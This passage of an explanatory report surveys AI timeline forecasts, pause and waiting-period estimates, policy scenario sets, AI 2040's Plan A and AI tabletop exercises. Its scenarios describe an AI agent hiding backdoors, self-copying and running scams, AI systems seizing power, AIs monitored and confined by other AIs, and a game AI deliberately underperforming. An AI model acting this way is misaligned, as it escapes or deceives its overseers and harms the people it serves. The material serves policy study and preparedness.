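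| Date of forecast | Milestone | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| December 2025 | AI that can do all of a company's coding | Mid-2032 |
| August 2026 | AI that can do all of a company's coding | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The last change is bigger than the table suggests, because a superhuman AI researcher is the hardest of these milestones to reach.

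Because the model had just missed badly, Lifland and colleagues also used several simpler methods to date the superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste along a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the rising share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up that each point on a capability index brings | July or December 2027 |
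| Extend the speed-up that staff report in their own work | Mid-2028 |
| Use a small model of Davidson's, assuming that software alone can drive an explosion | During 2027 |
| Use the AI Futures Model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The earliest date comes from filtering a model's runs, the method with the least support. Filtering works well if the model is sound and only its settings were wrong. Here the match was so unlikely that few runs could have passed the filter, and those that did may have reached the right number for the wrong reason. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date moved later because fewer of the remaining runs assumed such rapid growth.

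The simple methods are easier to follow, but most of them depend on about a year of data from one company. If METR has misjudged Anthropic's pace, or how much of it is due to AI, several of these dates are wrong. METR's own range of 1.3 to 3 is wide. If AI is responsible for 80 percent of the gain, that range corresponds to an AI speed-up of about 1.2 to 2.5. The low end would have surprised few people. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

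Mowshowitz agrees that forecasts should move earlier, but he thinks some people have overreacted. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 percent, though not far below. He thinks much of the change in people's forecasts only makes up for not having believed what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months about their own progress. He also warns that when progress speeds up further progress, a small error in the rate of acceleration can change a predicted date by a lot. He would distrust any plan that works only if the decisive events come in 2027, as well as any plan that assumes they won't.

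### What a delay would gain

A model of the loop can also estimate how long a policy would delay dangerous capabilities. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying the pretraining of its next model by six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, when a model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the decision postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he suspects the true figure is slightly higher.

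A six-week delay shrinks to a few days because Anthropic's staff and existing models keep finding better algorithms in the meantime. The next model starts late but benefits from those algorithms.

Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger new model to improve later ones. Lifland thinks this would delay progress considerably more. If the wait applied to every improved model from January 2027, a superhuman AI researcher would arrive about two months later, and AI better than top experts at virtually everything about three and a half to five months later. Anthropic has said it will try a 14-day wait. Keeping that up throughout takeoff would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively.

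In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the AI Futures Project's model. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay can be longer than the wait because the wait slows work on each successive model, and these delays add up. They still conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the "extra year or two" he hopes for, because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

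Their results and Lifland's are not independent, since they come from the same numerical model. Both depend on how much research ability improves from one AI model to the next. If the improvement were large, the company would lose much more by having to wait for the new model, and the same rule would gain more time.

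## Sets of contrasting futures and recommended paths

Between April 2025 and November 2026, Eli Lifland pushed his forecasts for automated AI research back by two years, then brought them forward by several. A government that had planned around any one of his dates would have had to start again. Analysts can instead describe several very different futures and look for policies that would work tolerably well in most of them.

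Suppose a government compares two policies in four futures. Policy A gains 100 points in three of them and loses 50 in the fourth, while policy B gains 20 in all four. A cautious government might choose B because it never does harm, but A is better on average unless the fourth future has more than a 53 percent chance of happening. Most sets of AI futures come without probabilities, so a government can use them to see where a policy would fail, but not to judge whether avoiding that failure is worth giving up the policy's benefits in other futures.

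### Five futures and ten endings

*The future of AI*, written for policymakers by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, presents five scenarios, each with two endings. The scenarios differ in whether AI automates its own research and improves fast or progress flattens out, and in whether development is concentrated in one dominant organisation or spread among many.

| Scenario | Shared story | Ending A | Ending B |
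|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Good training data runs out and progress slows. | Investors flee, but cheap AI becomes an everyday tool. | Hackers misuse a freely available model, and trust in online life collapses. |
| Big AI | A few American companies dominate. | European rivals keep the market open. | The companies cut off services to Europe in a dispute over regulation. |
| Diplomacy | An AI escapes, and frightened governments start to cooperate. | A treaty creates a licensing system. | The United States and China drift back into a race. |
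| Arms race | Both countries run secret military AI projects. | They go to war over Taiwan. | They reach an uneasy truce, with Europe as a third power. |
| Take-off | AI improves itself until people rarely overrule it. | Life is prosperous, but people are no longer fully in charge. | AI systems seize power and build a successor that rules humanity. |

The Centre for Future Generations started from 25 factors and kept nine, including whether a reliable alignment method exists and whether one developer is at least a year ahead. Treating each of the nine as a yes-or-no question gives 2^9, or 512, combinations, compared with four in the two-by-two procedure. The team discarded combinations it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest. It added the two headline variables as a rough guide for readers, and admits that they are not precisely defined.

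### From one agreement to two endings

The Diplomacy scenario assumes that AI speeds up its own development, that alignment lags behind, and that a public scare makes governments act. In September 2027 the leading company releases an agent called Nova, which had hidden several back doors in the company's systems months earlier while helping engineers improve security. A user tells Nova to make money quickly by trading cryptocurrency. It finds one of the back doors, copies itself to rented servers and starts running scams. It has made about $140,000 by the time the company and the US military's cyber command shut it down.

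The sum is small, but the public is shocked, and governments agree to pay for alignment research. In February 2029 another company says it can no longer make its newest model safe to release. Its filters catch 95 percent of attempts to get around the model's safeguards, and a single success might help terrorists build a biological weapon. The company asks for a ban on models above a certain level of ability, including those used only inside companies. The United States and China instead stop their companies from releasing more capable models to the public, but let them keep developing such models privately.

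In the first ending, researchers invent a tool that detects when an AI is being deceptive, and use older, trusted models to check new ones. In 2031 dozens of countries sign a treaty requiring companies to have a licence to build advanced AI. Inspectors visit the companies, and the member countries share the revenue from a 25 percent tax the companies pay. World economic growth eventually reaches 7 percent a year, though a few licensed companies hold much of the power.

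In the second ending, AI stops reasoning in readable text, and independent scientists can't study the newest models because nobody is allowed to release them. Negotiators can't agree on how to check for secret projects. In 2031 the US government lets the leading company run a limited number of AI researchers in secure government computers for a year. China does the same within days, and both militaries treat the trial as a race.

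A policymaker could learn from this that a ban on public release should come with access for vetted outside researchers. The story is weaker evidence that cooperation leads to safe AI, because the good ending also depends on a technical breakthrough that the writers assumed.

### One policy in all five futures

Anyone can download, run and alter the weights, or trained numbers, of an open-weight model. Governments have considered banning publication of the most powerful ones. All five stories deal with such models, so a reader can see what an early limit might have changed.

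| Scenario | What happens to open-weight models | What an early limit might have done |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | They keep prices low in one ending. In the other, a group removes a model's safeguards and criminals use it to attack companies and city governments. | Raised prices in the first ending and prevented much of the damage in the second |
| Big AI | The United States restricts them. Europe builds competitive open models in one ending but not in the other. | Strengthened the American companies, especially if Europe had no alternative |
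| Diplomacy | The two powers ban the largest ones in 2029. | Kept dangerous models from terrorists, but also from independent safety researchers |
| Arms race | Chinese companies stop publishing theirs and join a state project. | Very little, since the danger comes from secret projects and spies steal the closed models anyway |
| Take-off | Terrorists use an altered model to help make a virus, which kills a few people. | Made the attack harder, but left the most powerful closed systems free to take over |

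A permanent ban does badly in Big AI, and no limit does badly in Plateau's second ending. Restricting only the models that tests show to be dangerous, while supporting competing suppliers, would probably do better than either across the scenarios. The restriction would also have to come early, because in Plateau governments pass a ban after the attacks, when nobody can recall the copies already online.

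However, the set may make limits look better than they are. The Centre for Future Generations left out the future in which powerful open-weight models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because it thought misuse was more relevant to policy, not because it considered that future unlikely. This makes sense for planning against disasters, but anyone weighing the drawbacks of a ban also needs to see the future in which the ban was unnecessary.

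### Official sets

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates scenarios that the British government first developed in 2023. The original team combined the extremes of five uncertainties into 32 worlds, removed the incoherent ones to leave 13, and had experts vote for the five most varied and informative. The new version has six uncertainties: capability, who has access to the best models, security, adoption, job losses and international cooperation. Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 for every uncertainty.

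Of the five scenarios, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" have the lowest AI capability score. Access is much wider in Open Frontier, and its security score is 2, compared with 4 in Slow Burn. In "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", AI can do most of what a remote worker can, but people stay involved in most tasks only in Augmented Growth. If an employment policy worked in one and failed in the other, its success would depend more on how companies use AI than on what AI can do. In the fifth scenario, "Take-Off", AI systems have concealed goals and control critical systems.

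The British scenarios leave out any government action, so officials can add a policy and see what changes. This makes them easier to test policies with than the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios, in which governments have already responded. But the Government Office for Science generally assumes that more capable AI leads to wider use, and lists this as a limitation. Its set therefore leaves out a future close to the one Narayanan and Kapoor expect, in which AI is extremely capable but organisations adopt it slowly.

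The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) is narrower in scope. It describes four scenarios in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It rates AI on nine abilities, from language to handling objects, and adds variants such as AI that cannot keep learning and AI that works only on computers. Evidence up to October 2025 did not rule out any of the four scenarios. The first is already out of date, because it assumed that capabilities would stay roughly at their 2025 level. Even the lowest British score means AI substantially more capable than that of mid-2026.

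The OECD set is useful for asking which jobs or school subjects would still matter at each level of AI ability. It isn't enough on its own to test a policy against concentrated power, because it varies what AI can do but not who controls it.

### Finding the gaps in a government's defences

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, start from the capabilities a government would need. They warn against preparing only for the most likely disaster. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans for it did not anticipate a disease that, like COVID-19, people could spread without symptoms. A badly chosen set of scenarios can also mislead planners. Twelve of the 15 scenarios that the United States used for emergency planning in the 2000s involved terrorism, which skewed the list of things to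 prepare.

To avoid this, Mengesha and colleagues chose their axes first and then looked for a scenario to fit each combination. They studied four kinds of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attack and cyberattack. For concentration of power they asked three questions, whose answers give eight types of case.

| Axis | Question |
|---|---|
| Intent | Is someone deliberately trying to gain this power? |
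| Legitimacy | Does that actor have the authority to use AI for this purpose? |
| Autonomy | Does AI take the decisive action itself, or does a person have to approve it? |

A general who plans a coup with AI advice acts deliberately and without authority, and people still give the orders. An elected government that automates its offices until it no longer needs its citizens may break no law and not intend that result. A court order might help against the general if soldiers obeyed it, but it would not help against the government if it had broken no law. A set of scenarios that varied only the number of AI companies would not show this difference.

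Mengesha and colleagues then listed 65 measures a government might take, such as cutting off an AI system's computing power. For each scenario, they ask whether a measure would help, whether the government could improvise it in time, whether anything could replace it, and what harm it might cause. So far they have rated only 13 of the 65, each at most twice, and they treat the results as illustrative. Bringing institutions together and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most ways of setting priorities, but lower when only measures that could stop a crisis outright counted. The raters thought governments would find it harder to improvise a response to concentrated power or loss of control than to a biological attack or cyberattack.

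None of the 13 measures was indispensable in the scenario "Winning the AGI Race", so either the list has a gap or emergency measures are unsuited to that problem. Mengesha and colleagues also preferred crises with a clear beginning. This makes it easier to say when a government should step in, but it gives less coverage to gradual disempowerment, in which no single event marks the start of a crisis.

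They gave the scenarios no probabilities, and they acknowledge that this isn't neutral. If every scenario counts equally, a measure useful in ten of them looks twice as valuable as one useful in five, even if the five are far more likely. How valuable a measure looks then depends on which scenarios were chosen, rather than on how likely they are.

### Can anyone write a story in which the policy works?

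A set of futures tests a policy in several worlds, usually without much detail, whereas a prescriptive scenario follows one plan closely through one world. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes testing such plans by writing a plausible story in which the policy makes things better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether everyone is already doing what best serves their own interests.

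If the United States beats China to AGI by a year, it could use that year to sabotage China's projects, sell China the technology or wait for it to catch up. Each choice leads to a different future, and we can't tell from the goal of beating China alone which one its supporters want. Retraining programmes have a similar problem. Past machines left other jobs for displaced workers to move into, but AGI could learn those jobs too.

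Laws that make AI companies pay for damage fail for another reason. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain must decide whether to stop using Agent-4 while China is two months behind, and the prospect of a lawsuit would hardly affect that decision. The same law might do much more good in a scenario about criminals misusing AI, where courts still function and companies have time to respond. Whether a policy passes therefore depends on which future the tester imagines, and writing that future down at least lets others argue about it.

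The exercise also led the group to change its own plan. The group wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder, but noticed that the technology needed to check compliance did not exist yet. It added an urgent programme to develop it.

A believable story doesn't prove that a plan is good. The AI Futures Project compares it to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid. A client should require one, but it isn't enough to win the contract. Details can make a writer too confident, and the rule that actors follow their interests can mislead when leaders act out of pride or anger. The writer also decides how rivals behave, so a weak plan can seem to work because the rivals in the story cooperate.

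### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project applied the test to its own recommendation in *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026. In the story, the plan delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the American government makes only good choices in the story, while other countries follow their own interests and sometimes try to cheat. The post is sympathetic to the scenario, since its author, Scott Alexander, wrote a small part of it.

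In the late 2020s, after several alarming advances, the American president offers China a joint system for regulating AI. China accepts because it shares some of the same fears and because it is losing the race and would be better off with an enforced tie. Neither country trusts the other, so the agreement has to work even if both want to cheat.

The plan begins with chips, because only a few companies can design or make advanced AI chips and inspectors can follow each new one from the factory. Sales records and the enormous power needs of data centres help inspectors find existing chips, and the planners estimate that inspectors could locate 98.5 percent. Each country moves its chips to data centres that the other can inspect, using monitoring equipment that would take one or two years to develop. Each can also destroy the other's computing capacity, so neither would gain from openly breaking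 the deal.

*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a plan in which training of new models pauses while the system is set up. From the early 2030s, both governments raise a shared limit on AI capability. Companies still build and sell models below the limit, and the public can use them. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, frontier laboratories must publish their training methods, and several companies in several countries stay at about the same level.

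In the mid-2030s, the limit stops rising when AI is about as capable as the best human experts. Millions or billions of copies then work on alignment. Safety depends mainly on confining them, because nobody yet knows whether they can be trusted. The data centres' connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AI systems from other companies and countries monitor them for suspicious behaviour. The planners don't expect these measures to contain a superintelligence, so they stop short of building one.

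These AI systems also transform the economy, and its growth needs limits too. If one economy grew by 150 percent a year and its rival by 100 percent, the first would grow about ninefold relative to the second in ten years (1.25^10 ≈ 9.3). Both governments therefore confine AI-driven industry to special zones that the other side can monitor.

Around 2040, once researchers are very confident they have solved alignment, AI gets the final say over matters such as the launch of nuclear weapons, while elected and other human leaders keep control of ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards, though Astral Codex Ten says this timing is mainly for the sake of the story and that waiting longer would by then carry much less risk.

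### How the plan could fail

An appendix to AI 2040 describes how the plan might fail. Officials see warning signs but talk themselves out of acting on them, or a national leader expands his AI projects and dares the rest of the world to stop him. The threat to destroy chips could deter the leader, but it would not help with the officials, who have all the evidence they need and misread it.

The deal could also collapse. The nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years, while the American and Russian treaties limiting nuclear weapons lasted decades before lapsing in 2026. The plan is therefore designed to finish its main work within ten or twenty years.

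Hidden chips are another reason to hurry. If software became twice as efficient every year, after about six years 1.5 percent of the original chips could do the work of the whole stock. The planners think a secret project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, but that estimate depends on how well they slow improvements to algorithms. The duty to publish research makes this harder, because a secret project can read the publications.

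A commenter in a discussion that the AI Futures Project joined thinks the plan's main weakness is that someone might discover a method efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware. The commenter would limit who may share AI research, or preferably end the sharing altogether. The planners reply that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. They add that both governments would still have the method, and each could use it without the other knowing.

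Other critics accept the inspections but want a halt lasting decades. AI 2040 includes a shorter sketch of such a halt, called Plan S, and one of its authors concedes that Plan S might be better than Plan A. Supporters hope people will use the time to become wiser, perhaps by raising human intelligence through biology. The same author thinks this is almost impossible for most people within 30 years. A secret project would also gain a bigger advantage under a total halt, because nobody else would have comparable AI for defense.

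The Centre for Future Generations' Diplomacy scenario gives further reasons to doubt verification. Its negotiators worry that countries could remove monitoring devices, make unmarked chips or bribe inspectors. Plan A addresses some of these concerns by putting inspectors in the factories and assuming that a little cheating will succeed. It is less convincing on how two suspicious governments would agree about what an AI's odd behaviour means, since they can't settle that by counting chips.

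Plan A would also give governments great power over who may own advanced chips, how capable AI may become and where industry may expand. Astral Codex Ten warns that chips and algorithms may improve until ordinary university computers can train dangerous AI, and that no deal between countries that distrust each other could then work. Stopping that improvement entirely might require measures that look authoritarian, or a general economic slowdown. If alignment took longer than planned, governments would have to choose between such measures and letting the deal lapse. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks a frightened government would go further and take over the AI companies, an option the story leaves out, although American law might allow it. A president who took over the companies would be much better placed to attempt an AI-enabled coup.

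In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman has the opposite worry, that an American president can't just order all this. Private companies own the data centres, Congress controls spending, courts protect property, and the Senate has to approve treaties. These obstacles could stop the plan from starting, but they are also among the checks that would keep a president from abusing it, so a version that removed them would be easier to carry out but more dangerous.

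Some readers of Astral Codex Ten asked what happens if progress is slower than the planners expect. Plan A works in a world heading for superintelligence in 2030. In the Plateau scenario, countries would spend heavily on inspecting chips that were never going to produce superintelligence, and might delay useful inventions. The case for developing technology to check what data centres are doing depends less on fast progress. Lacking that technology keeps the agreement weak in Diplomacy, and gives the United States a reason to refuse China's offer of a pause in Arms race. In Plateau the research would be wasted, but that is a much smaller loss than a war over Taiwan.

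## Tabletop exercises: what people do when they play out a scenario

In a tabletop exercise, participants play governments, companies and sometimes the AI itself, and a facilitator tells them what their choices lead to. Different people therefore decide what each side does, whereas in *AI 2040* the AI Futures Project decided both what the American president offers China and how China replies. Armed forces have long used tabletop exercises to train officers, and several groups now use them to explore how advanced AI might arrive.

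### Roles, turns and rulings

Intelligence Rising, which Shahar Avin and colleagues described in a 2020 paper, is unusually well documented. Four teams usually play the governments of the United States and China and two technology companies. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), a game takes four to five hours, and the designers have struggled to shorten it.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which each turn covers about two years. The teams negotiate, and then each team chooses two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of. It also divides its research capacity among projects on a chart that shows which advances in AI depend on which. A team can keep either choice secret. The facilitator then works out the results of all the choices at once, using judgement, dice,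 and each team's scores for money, military strength, political influence and hacking ability.

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. About an hour in, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator ruled that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which has the world's most advanced chip factories.

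The rest of such a turn might go like this. Before learning of the export ban, the Chinese team secretly ordered hackers to steal an American company's research. The company has publicly promised to finish its safety work before building a stronger model, but has secretly put all its researchers on it. The facilitator compares the two sides' hacking scores, rolls a die, and tells the Chinese team in private that the theft succeeded. The Americans think the ban has increased their lead, but the gap has closed. The facilitator lowers the score for global stability and announces that AI has put many people out of work, and the next turn begins.

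If a team builds the most advanced AI on the chart, which is roughly AGI, a dice roll helps decide whether it is safe. Several teams often reach this level in the last turn, and each rolls separately. If each of three systems has an 80 percent chance of being safe, the chance that all three are safe is 51 percent, and one unsafe system is enough for a bad ending.

### Other ways to design a game

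The AI Futures Project starts its game in April 2027 of its *AI 2027* scenario, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. The project chose this point because it is much less confident in the scenario after that, when governments might start to consider extreme measures. Hundreds of people took part in the runs that informed *AI 2027*. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists.

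One player takes the part of the AI. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler recalls rolling dice to determine what his AI valued. It was not evil, but it would choose its own survival over what was right for humanity if the two conflicted. Another player represented everyone working on AI safety. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, and Adler's AI became more capable with each round.

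RAND runs shorter exercises under the name Day After AGI. In most of them, participants play the US president's senior security advisers, and the facilitator plays the national security adviser, who has called the meeting. The players hear about a crisis, discuss what to do and recommend a response. In the second turn, they learn that the situation has changed, usually for the worse, and the facilitator asks them to reconsider their recommendation. Some groups also discuss what could have been done beforehand to prevent the crisis or limit the damage.

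| | AI Futures Project | Intelligence Rising | Day After AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 4 hours | 4 to 5 hours | 2 hours |
| Players | 8–14 | Usually 8–12 | 10–16 |
| Who plays the rivals? | Other players | Other players | Nobody |
| What decides the next events? | The players' choices and the facilitator | The players' choices, the facilitator and dice | A script |
| Sessions | More than 30 | 43 in the published review, from 2020 to 2024 | 52 by autumn 2025, in nine scenarios |

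The RAND total comes from Girven, who helps run the programme. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts it in the hundreds. RAND's second turn follows a script, so a group's first decision cannot change what happens next. The exercises can show what officials would want to know in a crisis, but not how a rival would respond to them.

### What keeps happening

Games in which players control the rivals tend to go wrong in similar ways.

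| Event | Intelligence Rising | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| Companies race each other | Almost always, if research is public | The race has begun before the game starts |
| Theft of research, or other cyberattacks | Very common | Every run |
| Governments fail to keep up with companies | Most games | Some runs |
| An agreement to slow down or to build AGI jointly | A few games, usually with at least one party cheating | No count |
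| China invades Taiwan | About a third of the most recent games, mainly over chips | Some runs |
| The side that is behind attacks the leader | "Quite a few" games | No count, but a few runs end in a world war |
| A team delays releasing its most advanced AI for safety | Never | No count |

In almost every game of Intelligence Rising, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to release its most advanced AI the chance to wait. No team took it, even though many players knew a lot about the risks. In at least 10 of the 43 games, most players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, most were training to do so. The offer came when the game was nearly over, so a team had little to gain by waiting. Some teams did pause earlier, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that this often prevented a catastrophe.

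Government teams mostly reacted to problems that had already appeared. Some players were still working on misinformation and data rules when companies were close to AGI or were automating jobs on a large scale. Elections also distracted the American team, which sometimes used its actions to try to win the next one.

The two countries often tried to cooperate too late. When they negotiated near the end, they usually failed to find terms both could accept. The country that was behind could see its rival's AI as a threat to its existence and attack before the rival could use it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that each side would have to promise to leave the other's system of government alone. They admit that nobody knows how to make such a promise binding on a country that has just acquired the world's most powerful technology.

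### Officials in a crisis

RAND's exercises show in more detail why a government might be slow or divided. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of one crisis. In the first turn, the group hears that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has already built AGI and asks for government support.

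The groups needed to know whether either claim was credible, and whether the first country to have AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Participants who expected such an advantage wanted aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those most worried about falling behind China wanted to speed up American companies or hold China back. Those most worried about safety were willing to give up some of the lead for an understanding with China. Their estimates of how much time they had depended partly on how they defined AGI, so disputes over definitions would matter in a real crisis too.

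In another scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, power and water systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. All four groups in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) spent time on that question, because the possible answers called for incompatible responses. If China was responsible, participants wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. If an AI had escaped human control, they would need China's help to shut down networks before it spread. In the second turn, participants learn that it was an AI. They doubted that the government could shut down the affected machines selectively, or that it knew which to shut down first.

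*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants. The scenario was a pandemic caused by the accidental release of a virus that AI had helped to create. Participants disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. Their first priority was better monitoring for new diseases, which would be useful either way.

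*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 in each session. The officials played cabinet members whose government had publicly backed the company behind FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that criminals were using for cyberattacks. Acting against the company meant admitting their own mistake, and they could judge the model's risks only from what the company told them. They spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and found international negotiations too slow to help. In the second turn, an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards appeared, and the officials lost the influence they'd had through the company.

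These three sessions, held with real officials, support the finding that governments act late. They also suggest that investing in a national AI company to gain influence over the technology may make a government more reluctant to use that influence, a cause of delay that a scenario writer might overlook.

### How much the designers put in

When governments fall behind in Intelligence Rising, it is partly because of the game's rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, and each team has only two policy actions per turn. The facilitator also secretly asks each party to an agreement whether it wants to cheat, which may put the idea into players' heads.

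In the AI Futures Project's games, dice determine whether the AI is misaligned, so the number of games with a misaligned AI is not evidence of how likely misalignment is. Facilitators must also decide how persuasive a superhuman AI would be. One player who saw AI win largely through persuasion doubted that real systems would be that persuasive. The games and *AI 2027* can't be used to confirm each other, because the games helped shape the story and now start from its plot.

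Players also bring their own assumptions. In Intelligence Rising, the Chinese government usually behaved more responsibly than the American one, and a change from a Democratic to a Republican president tended to end badly. Most of the players came from Europe and the United States, and five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, in which many people work on AI risk. These results may reflect how such people imagine China and the Republican Party more than what either would do. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that even American players were bad at switching from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other.

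RAND recruits more people with government experience, but they aren't always the majority. Of the 50 participants in the four cyberattack exercises, 17 were current or former government principals or staff, and the rest were analysts. One group consisted entirely of government people, while another had only one such person. Real advisers also have a department's staff to consult and a career to protect, and they usually have more than two hours.

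War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* says that wargame players have a strong bias toward action, and that wargames also suffer from small numbers of runs and uncontrolled variables. Someone who sets aside an afternoon to play a president will probably want to use the president's powers. Players also know that the game ends that day, so they face few consequences for starting a war in the last turn.

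The counts are weak evidence even about the games themselves. The Intelligence Rising review draws on the reflections of three facilitators who had also designed the game and had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Its claims about what "usually" happened therefore rely partly on their memories. All four groups in RAND's cyberattack exercises raised the same main issues, but if only half of all possible groups would raise a given issue, there would still be a one in sixteen chance that all four did.

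A proper test would change one thing at a time. For example, researchers could test whether a way of verifying treaties helps by randomly assigning players to many games with it and many without it. Nobody has done this on the scale needed. The AI Futures Project has tried versions with different starting conditions, but a single pair of games can settle little, as one player's comparison shows. In one game, a cautious, competent American government led an agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, China was the cautious power, the American side behaved more as players expected, and the AIs won. The player thought China had too little computing power and influence to make others accept a pause, but the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought the Chinese team could have played more boldly.

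### Moves that one author would miss

Having only a few runs matters much less when the aim is to find possibilities. A single run can reveal a move nobody had considered, and researchers can then examine whether it makes sense.

In one AI Futures game, the American company's AI was aligned, but the other players didn't know this. Whenever Western governments tried to use its full abilities, it deliberately held back. This horrified them because they took it as evidence of misalignment. The AI's player explained afterwards that the AI had been trying to make the transition to advanced AI go smoothly. In *AI 2027*, signs of holding back help to expose Agent-4, which is misaligned. The game suggests that the same evidence could lead people to shut down an aligned system.

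In another run, every AI was misaligned, but they all refused to start an intelligence explosion because they doubted that they could control the superintelligences it would produce. This differs from Bostrom's account, in which an AI improves itself as soon as it can. An AI that can't yet align its successors has a reason to wait, and its caution might give people more time.

Players also discover how one event changes the value of something else. In one game, missile strikes destroyed many data centres, so each month's chip production in Taiwan became a much larger share of the world's remaining computing power, which made the island even more worth fighting over. In the same game, a power struggle inside an American AI company made it important who physically controlled the computers and who could write the AI's standing instructions, which an author who had already chosen the winner might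 not have considered.

The AI is the hardest role to play. Adler expected that a real superintelligence would come up with better plans than his. A game with a dozen players can reveal moves that a single author would not think of, but it will still miss those that none of the players can think of.

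## Experiments on how scenarios change people's judgement

Adding events to a story can never make it more probable. Psychologists call this the conjunction rule (P(A and B) ≤ P(B)). The added detail can still make the ending easier to believe, an effect psychologists have been measuring since the early 1980s.

### Forecasters and the invasion of Poland

In July 1982 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would suspend relations. The second group's average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.47 percent, more than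 three times the first group's 0.14 percent, even though two events together cannot be more probable than one of them alone.

Students made the same mistake. Some estimated the chance that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in 1983, and their average answer was 2.2 percent. Others estimated the chance that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood, and their average was 3.1 percent.

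The causal link between the events matters most. Tversky and Kahneman asked students which was more probable, that a man had had a heart attack or that he had had one and was over 55. The second answer is always wrong, but 58 percent chose it. When the heart attack and the age belonged to two unrelated men, only 29 percent made the mistake. In another test, one group of students ranked the likelihood that a man "killed one of his employees to prevent him from talking to the police", and another group ranked the killing with no motive given. On average, the group given the motive ranked the killing as likelier. Scenario writers routinely supply causes and motives. *AI 2027*, for example, explains that Agent-4 wants influence because its training rewarded success far more than honesty.

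Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are to happen. Suppose a forecaster gives an invasion of Poland a 1 percent chance, and a break in relations after an invasion a 40 percent chance. The chance of both is 0.4 percent, but the forecaster still has the 40 percent in mind and gives a higher estimate as a result.

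However, each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version of the question, so none contradicted themselves. The people who estimated the break alone may not have thought of Poland. If an invasion followed by a break had a 0.47 percent chance, their answer of 0.14 percent was too low. The experiment shows that the two averages can't both be right, but not which was closer to the truth. A scenario may therefore correct an estimate that was too low because nobody had thought of a way for the event to happen. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but objected to using them as the main way of judging probability.

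In *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, Collins discusses a broader objection from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who argued that many such biases disappear when researchers ask about frequencies instead of probabilities. There are no past takeovers to count, but readers can still imagine 100 futures that start like the present. In how many do people lose control to AI? In how many of those does a foreign power first steal the leading model? This framing makes it obvious that the second number can't be larger than the first.

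### From imagining to doing

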